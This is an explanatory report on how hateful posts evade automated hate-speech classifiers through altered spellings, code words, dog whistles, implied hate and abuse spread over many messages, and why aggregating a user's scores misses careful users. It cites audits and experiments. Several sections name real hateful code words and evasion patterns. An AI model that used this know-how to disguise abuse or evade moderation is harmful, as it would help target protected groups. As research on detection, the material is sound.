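# How coded language and careful users evade hate-speech classifiers, and why user-level aggregation can miss them

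## How posts are scored and users judged

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sex. Large platforms carry far more posts than human moderators can read, so they run much of their text through classifiers, which are programs that score each post by how likely it is to be hateful. A platform can act on a single post with a high score. It can also combine the scores of all of a user's posts to judge the user. Both methods depend on hateful posts scoring high, but the posts of people who write in code, or who keep their abuse mild and steady, often score low.

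### What counts as hate speech

No definition of hate speech applies everywhere. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses the term for any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, but adds that international human rights law contains no universal definition. Criminal law is usually narrower. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, but does not list sex, disability or sexual orientation. In the United States, the First Amendment has no exception for hate speech. The government may punish incitement to imminent lawless action and true threats of violence, but not a slur as such, as The Future of Free Speech's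 *Hate Speech and the First Amendment* (2026) explains.

Platforms write their own rules, which can prohibit much more than the law does. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids "direct attacks against people" on the basis of ten characteristics, including caste, disability, gender identity and serious disease. It mostly doesn't cover attacks on concepts and institutions. It also mostly excludes posts that repeat a slur to condemn it and posts in which people use a slur about themselves, if the intention is clear. The policy allows Meta to treat certain words as proxies for a protected characteristic, so a coded reference to a group can already break the rules, but detecting the reference is harder than prohibiting it.

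These standards treat an insult to women's intelligence differently. Meta removes it, the EU decision does not require any state to punish it, and no American government can punish it.

Researchers who build datasets for training classifiers also disagree about what counts as hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 such datasets and found that 17% reported no definition of what they were labelling, 53% borrowed an earlier one and 30% wrote their own. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared current models on four datasets. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another counts hostility based on any innate characteristic, so flagging the same post can be correct on one dataset and a false alarm on the other.

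### One post, from text to action

Suppose a user writes that the members of a named ethnic minority are vermin and should leave the country. The platform sends the text to a base classifier, a model that takes one post and returns a hate score. The score for a post t, written θ(t), ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the post is more likely to be hateful. The platform flags the post if θ(t) is at or above the post threshold, τT. If τT is 0.5, the platform flags a post that scores 0.93 but not one that scores 0.38.

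Many sites use a classifier built by another company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with Perspective API, which comes from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Each service takes in a text and returns several scores, one per category of harmful content. The customer chooses the threshold and the response. A platform can delete a post, hold it temporarily, put it behind an age barrier, attach a warning or stop recommending it. Some customers automate the decision entirely, which Jigsaw advises against. Others show the score to a human moderator, or send moderators only the posts that score close to the threshold, in which case a post at 0.45 may still get a human reader while a post at 0.2 will not.

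Much research relies on Perspective API, which scores toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes rude or disrespectful comments aimed at no particular group. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and researchers have often used its scores as ground truth for how toxic a community is. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the loss of this shared measurement tool.

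### How words become evidence

A conventional base classifier learns from thousands of posts that annotators have labelled as hateful or not. Training adjusts the model to make its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Words that appear mostly in posts labelled hateful come to raise a post's score, while those that appear mostly in harmless posts lower it.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models still in use, makes the arithmetic visible. It gives every word a weight, adds the weights of the words in a post to a fixed starting value, and turns the total z into a score:

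θ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an example with invented weights, the post about vermin starts at −2.0, the name of the minority adds 1.7, "vermin" adds 2.4 and the rest of the sentence adds 0.5. The total is 2.6 and the score is 0.93. If the writer leaves the group unnamed, trusting readers to know who is meant, and picks a milder insult with a weight of 1.0, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, although regular readers take the same message from both versions.

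Larger neural models read words in context instead of adding up fixed weights, but they still learn the patterns in their training labels. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words they were testing were labeled as hate. A model trained on such data learns to treat a group's name alone as evidence of hate. To measure this effect in commercial services, they changed only the identity word in a set of sentences. Sentences with the word "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the majority counterpart, about a quarter of the scale. This reliance on identity words raises the scores of harmless posts that mention a minority, and it leaves classifiers without a major source of evidence when a hateful post does not name its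 target.

The way researchers collect examples strengthens the effect. Of the 135 datasets Wang and colleagues reviewed, 73 gathered posts by searching for chosen keywords or hashtags. An expression not on the search list gets into such a dataset only by chance, for example because it shares a post with a listed word. Models trained on these datasets therefore get many examples of known slurs and very few of anything else.

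Newer systems can work without labelled examples of their own. A moderator writes the definition of hate speech into an instruction, and a large language model, or a smaller model built to choose among fixed answers, applies it. So far, this has not reliably resolved the disagreement over definitions. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets, giving each model the dataset's own definition. Agreement with the human labels rose significantly in eight of the 28 pairings, fell significantly in eight and did not clearly change in the other twelve. For some models, adding the definition changed more than a quarter of the verdicts on a dataset.

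### Counting mistakes

A classifier can fail by flagging a harmless post or by missing a hateful one. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful, and recall is the share of truly hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low.

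The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. Every row uses the same classifier and scores, and only the post threshold changes.

| Post threshold τT | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 48 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

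At a low threshold, the classifier flags nearly all the hateful posts, but also more than a hundred that aren't hateful. Setting the threshold high makes it right about four out of five posts it flags, but it then misses most of the hateful ones. F1 is highest in the middle row, though a platform that mainly wants to avoid wrongful removals could reasonably prefer the threshold in the bottom row.

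Precision also depends on how common hate is. In the middle row the classifier flags 72% of hateful posts and about 5% of harmless ones. If only 10 posts in 1,000 were hateful, the same rates would produce about 7 correct flags and 53 false ones, and precision would drop from 0.60 to roughly 0.12. Test sets usually contain a large share of hateful posts (24% to 69% in the four that Paschalides and colleagues used), so precision measured on them does not carry over to a platform where hate is rarer.

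The same trade-off appears between real models. On HateXplain, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 78% of the hateful posts, with a precision of 64%. Sol has the higher F1 score, about 0.70 to Luna's 0.64, but it missed more than three times as many hateful posts.

A classifier's scores can separate hateful from harmless posts better than its verdicts do. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of hateful and harmless statements that mostly avoid slurs, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, because many hateful statements scored above harmless ones but still fell below the threshold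 for flagging.

A classifier's score on one dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on individual datasets and measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. It reached 0.80 to 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on. The version trained on a collection of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments fell to 0.27 on a set of test cases written to probe specific abilities. Different definitions of hate speech may explain part of the drop, but the datasets also differ in their sources and annotators, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. *xList-Hate* (2026) suggests another possible cause, which is that trained detectors often learn shortcuts that work only in the dataset they were trained on.

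### From posts to users

Platforms that suspend accounts and researchers who study how hate spreads need to judge users. Marzea, Israeli and Tsur (2025) argue in *Social Hatred* that detecting hateful users matters as much as detecting hateful posts. The usual method, user-level aggregation, combines the scores of a user's posts into a single value, sometimes with other evidence such as the user's connections, and flags the user if that value reaches a user threshold, τU.

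A made-up user has five posts. The post about vermin scores 0.93, and a cruder insult to the same minority scores 0.62. The other three complain about a referee, the traffic and the weather, and score 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. With the post threshold at 0.5, a rule that counts flagged posts gives this user a 2. The average of the five scores is 0.40 and the highest is 0.93. The user then rewords the two hateful posts, which now score only 0.38 and 0.44 but are still clear to followers.

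| Rule | User threshold τU | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flagged posts | 2 | 2 (user flagged) | 0 (not flagged) |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.40 (not flagged) | 0.25 (not flagged) |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.93 (user flagged) | 0.44 (not flagged) |

The average misses this user even before the rewording, because three dull posts dilute the two hateful ones. The count and the maximum both work until the user changes the wording. The count loses the most information of the three, because it treats a post at 0.44 the same as a post at 0.08. The average partly reflects that difference, but a platform that lowered its user threshold to 0.25 to catch this user would also catch many people who merely argue about touchy subjects.

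*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an experiment on Nigerian social media, used a count rule to select its users: a person qualified by posting, reposting or liking at least two posts with a hate score above 0.9, so long as a second score indicated an ethnic target. The researchers checked 50 of the selected users by hand and judged that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. Because the check covered only people the rule had selected, it gives an estimate of precision but not of recall. The rule would not select anyone who only posted, reposted or liked posts scoring 0.85.

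After the rewording, the made-up user is a careful user, meaning someone who spreads hate while keeping every post below the post threshold. The term refers only to scores, so whatever the motive, it covers people who study what gets removed and word their posts to avoid it, as well as people who simply talk the way their circle does. Marzea and colleagues hope that aggregation will reinforce signals too weak to be decisive in any one post, but they list as a limitation that their method may completely fail to identify a user whose every post scores below the threshold. If the method counts flagged posts, the count for such a user is zero, however many hateful posts they write.

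There are four main views on how to respond to this evasion. Some people blame the base classifier and want models that understand coded language well enough to give such posts high scores. Supporters of user-level aggregation argue that all of a person's posts, taken together with their connections and the reactions they get, can reveal what no single post does. Others would use the classifier's scores to rank posts rather than to decide which ones are hateful, so that human reviewers can focus on the most suspicious. The most cautious view is that platforms should often leave coded and ambiguous speech alone, because the people they wrongly punish will include many who were joking, quoting or defending the group under attack.

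## How hateful messages get low scores

A hateful post can get a low score in four ways. The writer may change the spelling or form of a telling word, or use an ordinary word in a second, hateful sense. The post may imply a hateful claim using only ordinary language. Or the hostility may be spread across several messages, so that it isn't apparent in any one of them. Real posts often combine these methods, but each removes different evidence that the classifier needs, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

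### Eleven kinds of code

Altered spellings and second meanings are both kinds of coded language. A coded expression's intended meaning differs from its surface meaning, but people who know the code can still understand it. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted such expressions into 11 classes by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They deliberately left out the topic and the writer's motive. Two annotators applied the classes to 2,000 English-language posts from TikTok and Bluesky.

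| Class | What the writer does | What mainly changes | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Alters letters or spacing but keeps the word legible | Form | 151 |
| Phonetic substitution | Writes something that sounds like the intended word | Form | 331 |
| Formal compression | Shortens the expression to initials or a fragment | Form | 240 |
| Formal encoding systems | Applies a reversible rule, such as a cipher | Form | 63 |
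| Morpho-lexical encoding | Builds a new word from recognisable parts | Form | 56 |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches to another language or script | Form | 10 |
| Conventional sign reassignment | Uses an existing word or sign in a sense that a group has agreed on | Meaning | 128 |
| Referential alias encoding | Calls a known person or organisation by another name | Meaning | 29 |
| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Names something that resembles the subject or goes with it | Meaning | 45 |
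| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Uses emoji or other symbols | Meaning | 72 |
| Semantic circumlocution | Describes or hints at the subject without naming it | Neither | 135 |

The division between form and meaning is approximate, since an emoji can replace a single letter as well as a whole word. Circumlocution uses ordinary words in their ordinary senses, so it overlaps with implied hate. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the sample, 14.8% combined two or more classes. The counts don't show how common each class is online, because the researchers deliberately collected many posts likely to contain code.

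The sample includes coded talk about sex, drugs and self-harm as well as hate. Much of it is algospeak, altered or substitute wording that people use to avoid automated moderation, for both harmless and harmful purposes. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use the same methods to protect themselves, and that using coded wording does not in itself show harmful intent. A program that recognised every code would still have to determine whether the post attacks anyone.

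### Changed spelling or form

The made-up classifier in the previous section gave "vermin" a weight of 2.4 and the name of the minority a weight of 1.7. It has no weight for a spelling that never appeared in its training data. If the writer disguises "vermin", the total falls from 2.6 to 0.2 and the score from 0.93 to 0.55, which is still above a post threshold of 0.5. Disguising the group's name too lowers the total to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. Most readers would still easily recognize both words.

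Larger neural models break an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces that occur in other words, rather than discarding it. These pieces carry little of the evidence that the whole word would have supplied, though the rest of the sentence can make up for part of the loss.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a tool that streamers on the live-streaming platform Twitch can use to screen their chat. They had GPT-4o make small changes to 50 sensitive words and phrases in six different ways. AutoMod blocked all the unaltered versions, but for some kinds of change it blocked only 4%. It did catch certain very common slurs, though, under every kind of change except one.

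That exception suggests that altered spellings are the easiest disguise to counter, at least one word at a time. A strange spelling of a slur has few other uses, so a platform can add it to a blocklist without silencing many people. The blocklist will still silence some, because people who report or discuss abuse may disguise the word too.

### Ordinary words with a second meaning

An ordinary word is harder to block, and it may also lower the score because it appears in many harmless posts in the classifier's training data. Suppose the writer of the post about vermin replaces the minority's name with a household word that has a weight of −0.3. The total is then 0.6 and the score 0.65. The platform still flags the post because it contains "vermin". If the writer also replaces "vermin" with the milder insult from the previous section, which had a weight of 1.0, the score drops to 0.31. A code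 word for the target therefore works best in a post whose other words are also mild.

In September 2016, users of the anonymous message board 4chan launched a code of this kind under the name "Operation Google". According to BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, it appears to have been a response to an anti-harassment AI program from Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind Perspective API. The users made "Google" a derogatory term for Black people to try to get Google to filter out its own name. The code used the names of other technology companies for other groups, such as "Skype" for Jews. Mic's *4chan's new racist code* dates the posting of the full list to 21 September. To catch the abuse by blocking these words, a filter would also have had to stop a huge number of innocent messages.

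Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tried to separate the coded uses from the ordinary ones. They collected tweets that contained the code words and labelled them by hand until they had similar numbers of hateful and harmless tweets (1,048 and 951). A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word for a group and appeared to target that group. The harmless tweets included one about skyping with family and one that used several code words to warn a racist user that other people now understood the code.

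The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple model by today's standards. It recorded which common words a tweet contained but not their order. Since every tweet in the sample had a code word, the classifier had to rely on the other words. The terms most correlated with hateful tweets included political hashtags, the word "white", the verb "gas", and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around the names of Jews. Each was a weak signal alone (the highest correlation was 0.15), but together they allowed the classifier to find 83% of the hateful tweets. It also flagged 25% of the harmless ones.

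That false alarm rate would matter a great deal in practice, because most tweets that mention Google or Skype use the names in their ordinary sense. If one in twenty of these tweets were hateful, the same rates would produce about 42 correct flags and 236 false ones in every 1,000 tweets. The experiment also depended on the researchers already having the list of code words, and on many users writing openly violent things around those words, which a careful user would avoid.

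Magu and colleagues then ran the classifier on 23,401 tweets and used a threshold of four flagged tweets per user to list likely aggressors. They chose four to catch many such users with few false positives, but published no error rates for the list.

The 2016 code was artificial, and its words had no earlier connection with the groups they stood for. Dog whistles are usually less obvious. They are coded expressions that sound ordinary to most people but carry a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from American politics and online communities, and measured how they affect a classifier's scores.

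The researchers took 237 hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, each with a gap where the name of a group would go. They filled each gap with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle, using racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, and sent the resulting 7,665 sentences to Perspective API. For all three kinds of prejudice, the versions with dog whistles scored lower on average than the others for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

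Only the term in the gap changed, so it must have caused the drop. The drop could be larger or smaller in real posts, because some dog whistles fit awkwardly into a ready-made sentence and real writers can also soften the rest of the post. The comparison uses averages, so it does not show how many sentences would have passed a given threshold.

One less expected result was that the sentences with slurs scored lower on average than those with plain group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective API may not have recognised some slurs as references to a group at all. If so, a rare slur can work like a code word even when the writer isn't trying to hide anything. These results come from the 2023 version of a service that is about to close, and they are weak evidence of how a current language model would score the same sentences.

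A second meaning also gives the writer a defence. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, describes a local politician from the German far-right party AfD who shared a video in February 2026. Its text raised the idea that elites drink children's blood and the question of whether "an Austrian painter" (Hitler) had been right about this. It also included an emoji that antisemites use to mean Jews. After a national outcry, the politician denied having recognised any of these references. People who knew them could see what the video meant, but they could not tell from its words alone whether she knew them too.

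### Hate that the post only implies

Implicit hate speech conveys hate by implication, stereotype or allusion, without slurs or open attacks. Suppose someone writes that, with a mosque opening next month, the women of the town should enjoy their evening walks while they can. Every word has its usual meaning, but readers infer the hateful claim that Muslim men are a danger to women. A classifier that relies on hostile words would give the message a low score because it contains almost none.

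Marzea and colleagues use a table of eight example texts to show how three classifiers score different kinds of hidden hate. The classifiers are deHateBERT, a hate-speech model from 2020; Jigsaw's classifier; and a version of DistilBERT that the researchers had trained on their own data.

| Text | deHateBERT | Jigsaw | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on Muslims, with profanity | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
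| Insult to a Jewish comedian, with triple parentheses around the name | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| A well-known white supremacist slogan | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| A paraphrase of that slogan | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| A claim about the shrinking white share of the world's population | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Praise of white people for breeding most kinds of dog | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "White lives matter" | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
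| "Blue lives matter", a slogan in support of the police | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, deHateBERT and the Jigsaw classifier flag only the open attack. DistilBERT also flags the triple parentheses, probably because one of its training datasets consists of tweets by people who used that symbol. But it gives the white supremacist slogan 0.02 and a paraphrase of it 0.69, so it has not learned the slogan itself. Five of the eight texts score below 0.1 on deHateBERT, and four on DistilBERT.

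Marzea and colleagues do not regard the police slogan as hateful in itself, so its low scores are correct. The Jigsaw classifier gives it 0.01 and gives the six coded or implied texts between 0.24 and 0.40. It sensibly ranks the slogan below the other six, but all seven fall below the threshold and are classed as harmless. The eight examples were chosen, so they can illustrate this pattern but cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

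The researchers also asked two language models, now several generations old, which of the texts people might perceive as hate speech. GPT-4 picked the open attack, the triple parentheses, the slogan and its paraphrase. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the first two as hate speech and described the slogan, the paraphrase and the population claim as promoting white supremacist ideology without being explicitly hateful. The researchers' question directed both models to look for hate, which a person scrolling past these posts would have no particular reason to do.

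Some implied hate takes the form of fear speech, which tries to make people afraid of an ethnic or religious group, for example by claiming that the group plans to take over the country. In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) looked for fear speech about Muslims in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. They found 7,845 such messages, counting near-copies, from August 2018 to August 2019. Many relied on false history or rumours about crimes, and most contained no toxic statements. The researchers suggest that strict Indian laws against hate speech encourage people to write this way.

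On Perspective API, the fear speech had an average toxicity score of 0.48, against 0.57 for hate speech about Muslims. The difference is statistically significant but not large, and the two sets of posts differ in more than their content. The hate speech was 155 posts from a separate dataset, while the WhatsApp messages were unusually long, averaging about 500 words. Other WhatsApp messages mentioning Muslims, including news and quotations from the Quran, scored close to the fear speech, so a threshold low enough to catch the fear speech would also have caught many of them.

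A hate-speech model and a list of hateful Indian terms did no better at picking out the fear speech, with macro-F1 scores of only 0.49 and 0.53 in tests by Saha and colleagues. Despite its low toxicity, people shared fear speech more often than the other messages about Muslims, and it stayed in circulation for longer. About 10% of the users who posted it sent around 90% of it.

These measurements are five years old, but this kind of hostility is still a problem for moderation. The benchmark *SoftHateBench* (2026), for example, tests moderation models on hostility that works through reasoning and stays within platform policies.

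### What a live filter let through

The audit of AutoMod gives the clearest evidence of how a working platform handles implied hate. In December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla and colleagues used automated accounts to send messages from four research datasets in private Twitch channels. With the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting, AutoMod was only slightly more likely to block a hateful message (22%) than a harmless one (16%).

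AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful messages in DynaHate, whose writers had set out to fool classifiers, and 19% of those in a collection of real social media posts. It caught only 6% and 7% in the two datasets of implicit hate. Perspective API also missed most of the hateful statements in one of these two, ToxiGen.

Setting the filters to their highest level instead of their lowest active level improved performance by only about one percentage point. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the missed messages contained no profanity.

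To test whether adding a slur would get a message blocked, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and checked that none contained a slur. They then replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Nothing else in the messages had changed, including any claims about the group, so the slurs alone caused the blocks.

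The same reliance on words also leads AutoMod to block harmless messages. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense when the intention is clear. The researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive statements around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. These rates apply to messages built around a sensitive expression, not to harmless chat in general, but such messages include those in which people discuss prejudice or describe themselves.

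The 22% calls for some caution because the labels came from the datasets, and a post that annotators called offensive does not always break Twitch's rules. Some messages, most of them with slurs, also disappeared before they reached AutoMod, probably because Twitch removes certain words across the whole site. The figure therefore describes only AutoMod, not all of Twitch's moderation, and Twitch may have changed the tool since. These limitations do not explain why the filter stopped all 110 messages once they contained a slur.

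### Hostility spread over many messages

Sustained subtle abuse is hostility spread over many messages, each of which looks harmless alone. For example, a user who comments on local news every day might write "No need to ask who" under a report of a burglary, "Guess who gets the keys" under a story about new flats, and "Full again, I wonder why" under one about hospital queues. Regular readers soon understand that every comment is about the same minority, but a newcomer who sees only one may not.

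A standard base classifier has the same limitation as that newcomer. It calculates θ(t) from the text of one post, so the number of similar comments, their order and their shared target don't affect the score. Each of these comments might score 0.1, even the hundredth.

Shukla and colleagues checked whether AutoMod took surrounding messages into account. They sent 100 hateful messages to a chat, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed the same 100 messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35. Changing the order made no difference either. This shows that AutoMod judged each message separately, but the test does not measure how much sustained abuse gets through, because every hateful message in it was hateful by itself. Measuring that would require whole labeled conversations, and the researchers say more work is needed to create such datasets.

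The meaning of a single post can be split up in a similar way. On TikTok, the image, caption, sound, hashtags and on-screen text may each contribute part of the meaning, and a classifier that receives only the caption misses the rest. According to VOX-Pol, Brodersen and Fielitz coded 2,446 German- and English-language TikTok posts by hand, from a larger set gathered through 34 hashtags. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic, and another 19% could be read as antisemitic but weren't explicit. Ambiguous posts therefore far outnumbered open ones in this sample, but the figures don't show how common antisemitism is on TikTok, because the hashtags determined which posts were included.

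### When a low score is correct

Many of the low scores in this section are errors. Someone who knows the code can understand a disguised slur or a white supremacist slogan from the text alone, and so could a classifier with the same knowledge. The ToxiGen statements in the Twitch audit are a clear example, because Shukla and colleagues used only hateful ones that another classifier had scored at 0.8 or above. AutoMod therefore missed evidence that was in the text.

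Other posts have no hateful meaning on their own. "Guess who gets the keys" could come from the user who resents a minority, or from a tenant who suspects the landlord of favouring relatives. A classifier that uses only the text must give both posts the same score. Suppose 100 people post this sentence and five mean it as an attack on a minority. The most accurate score is then 0.05, and a threshold low enough to flag those five posts would also flag the other 95.

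Many dog whistles lie between these two cases. In the Twitter data that Marzea and colleagues used, some people put triple parentheses around a name to represent a hug. Sometimes the rest of the post shows which meaning the writer intended, as it often did with the 2016 code. When it doesn't, even a classifier that knows both meanings needs evidence from outside the post, such as the writer's other messages or readers' responses.

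## The case for classifiers that understand coded language

The most direct way to catch a careful user is to improve the base classifier. If a coded post scores below the threshold because the classifier misses its meaning, one that recognizes the meaning would score it higher, and the rules that combine a user's scores would start working again. The made-up user in the first section reworded two posts about a minority and lowered their scores to 0.38 and 0.44. Suppose a better classifier scores them 0.91 and 0.66. The user again has two flagged posts and a highest score above 0.90, so the count and the maximum both flag the user. The average still misses the user, as it did before the rewording.

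A classifier that understands coded language can catch the first coded post from a new account, while aggregation needs a history of posts. The classifier also doesn't need to know anything about the author. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) object to methods that use a person's history and social background, partly because those methods could leak private information.

The argument applies only to posts that an informed reader could understand from the text alone. Researchers have tried to give models that reader's knowledge by explaining how codes work in general, telling them what a particular expression can mean, and supplying facts about the people, events and symbols behind a post.

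### Explaining how codes work

Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether describing their taxonomy, a list of 11 classes of code, helps language models notice coded posts. They gave the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, and asked whether each post contained code and which words were coded. They used six prompts with the same instructions and four worked examples. One prompt had no taxonomy, four had taxonomies from earlier research, and one had the new taxonomy in full. The annotators had found code in 44.8% of the posts, so a program that always answered "no code" would have been right 55.2% of the time.

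| Model | Accuracy, no taxonomy | Accuracy, worst earlier taxonomy | Accuracy, best earlier taxonomy | Accuracy, full taxonomy | Coded posts found, no taxonomy | Coded posts found, full taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 76.6% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 60% | 77% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 72% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 67% | 73% |

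Every model was most accurate with the full taxonomy, but the gain over no taxonomy ranged from 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 1.0 for Sonnet 4.6. With it, Sonnet found more of the coded posts but also wrongly flagged 14% of the uncoded posts, up from 9%. Even the lowest of these accuracies was well above the 68% that a logistic regression classifier reached on posts gathered with different keywords from those in its training data.

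Two of the four earlier taxonomies made all three models less accurate than no taxonomy. One describes how Chinese writers disguise names, and the other comes from a study of wordplay on TikTok. The models may have treated a partial list as complete. With no taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 59% of the posts that contained ciphers and similar rule-based codes. It found 32% with the TikTok taxonomy and 95% with the full one. Removing any single class from the full taxonomy also lowered the model's accuracy, by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

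About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's additional correct answers came from Bluesky posts. Its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.0% on the 600 Bluesky posts, but only from 79.9% to 82.7% on the 1,400 TikTok captions. The overall gain of 5.8 points might have been quite different with another mix of posts.

The models were also better at recognising that a post was coded than at finding the coded expressions in it. With the full taxonomy, they marked between 59% and 66% of the coded expressions, and 71% to 72% of the expressions they marked were correct. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the altered spellings but only 57% of the ordinary words with an agreed second meaning, up from 40% with no taxonomy. Blocklists handle this last kind of code worst, so improvements there are especially valuable.

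To check whether the results depended on their own posts and labels, the researchers repeated the experiment on 800 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and annotated. About half contained coded language. The full taxonomy again gave the best accuracy on all three models, raising it from 58.3% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4, from 71.9% to 80.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 54.9% to 62.9% for DeepSeek V4. This time all the earlier taxonomies also helped. Sonnet, which had gained least in English, found 79% of the coded reviews, while GPT-5.4 found 42% and DeepSeek about a quarter.

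The prompt may explain much of DeepSeek's low figure. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026), who collected the reviews, gave an earlier DeepSeek model examples of the codes that reviewers use. That model found 79% of the coded reviews in their full collection. The models and samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wei and colleagues tried a similar idea on the harder task of detecting implicit hate. They described six kinds of encoding, including irony, metaphor and abbreviation, to three small open models from 2023, with mixed results. On a Chinese dataset, the larger of two Llama 2 models had an F1 score of 0.66 without the descriptions, and every version of the descriptions lowered that score. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets by American hate groups and their followers, the best version raised the same model's score from 0.33 to 0.43.

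The researchers got better results when they used the language model only to process the posts, then trained a logistic regression classifier on the long lists of numbers the model computes to represent their content. For the larger Llama 2 model, this alone raised the score on the Chinese dataset to 0.77, and adding the descriptions to the text raised it to as much as 0.81. The same procedure hurt Baichuan 2, another of the three models, whose score on a second English dataset fell from 0.55 to between 0.14 and 0.41, depending on what the descriptions included.

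### Checking a known expression

A moderator who already knows an expression's second meaning can give it to the model, which then only has to decide whether a given post uses that meaning. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues tested both this task and the harder one of spotting a dog whistle unaided (*Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, 2024).

In the unaided task, four models received 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly determined whether a sentence contained one 85% of the time, but only 60% of its answers about which expression was the dog whistle were correct. In many cases, a model flagged a sentence as suspect but then picked out provocative words that weren't coded. The 62 paid online workers who did the same tasks scored lower than GPT-4, at 67% and 49%.

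In the other task, the prompt contained a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences that used the expression, and the model had to pick out the coded uses. The researchers asked the same question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. In the best of these tests, 96% of the sentences that GPT-4 picked out were coded. Discarding inconsistent answers raised precision but lowered recall, because it also discarded some coded uses.

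Kruk and colleagues then ran the method on 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained expressions from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. It produced 16,550 examples of coded use. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85% used the expression in the glossary's sense and another 4% in a different coded sense. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a coded attack on Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals.

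Most of the remaining 11% came from people who referred to the coded meaning without attacking anyone. In one such passage from 2001, a member of Congress reported fears in the Muslim world that the United States would turn its campaign against terrorism into a war against Islam. GPT-4 had identified the coded meaning correctly, but removing the passage would have suppressed criticism of the prejudice.

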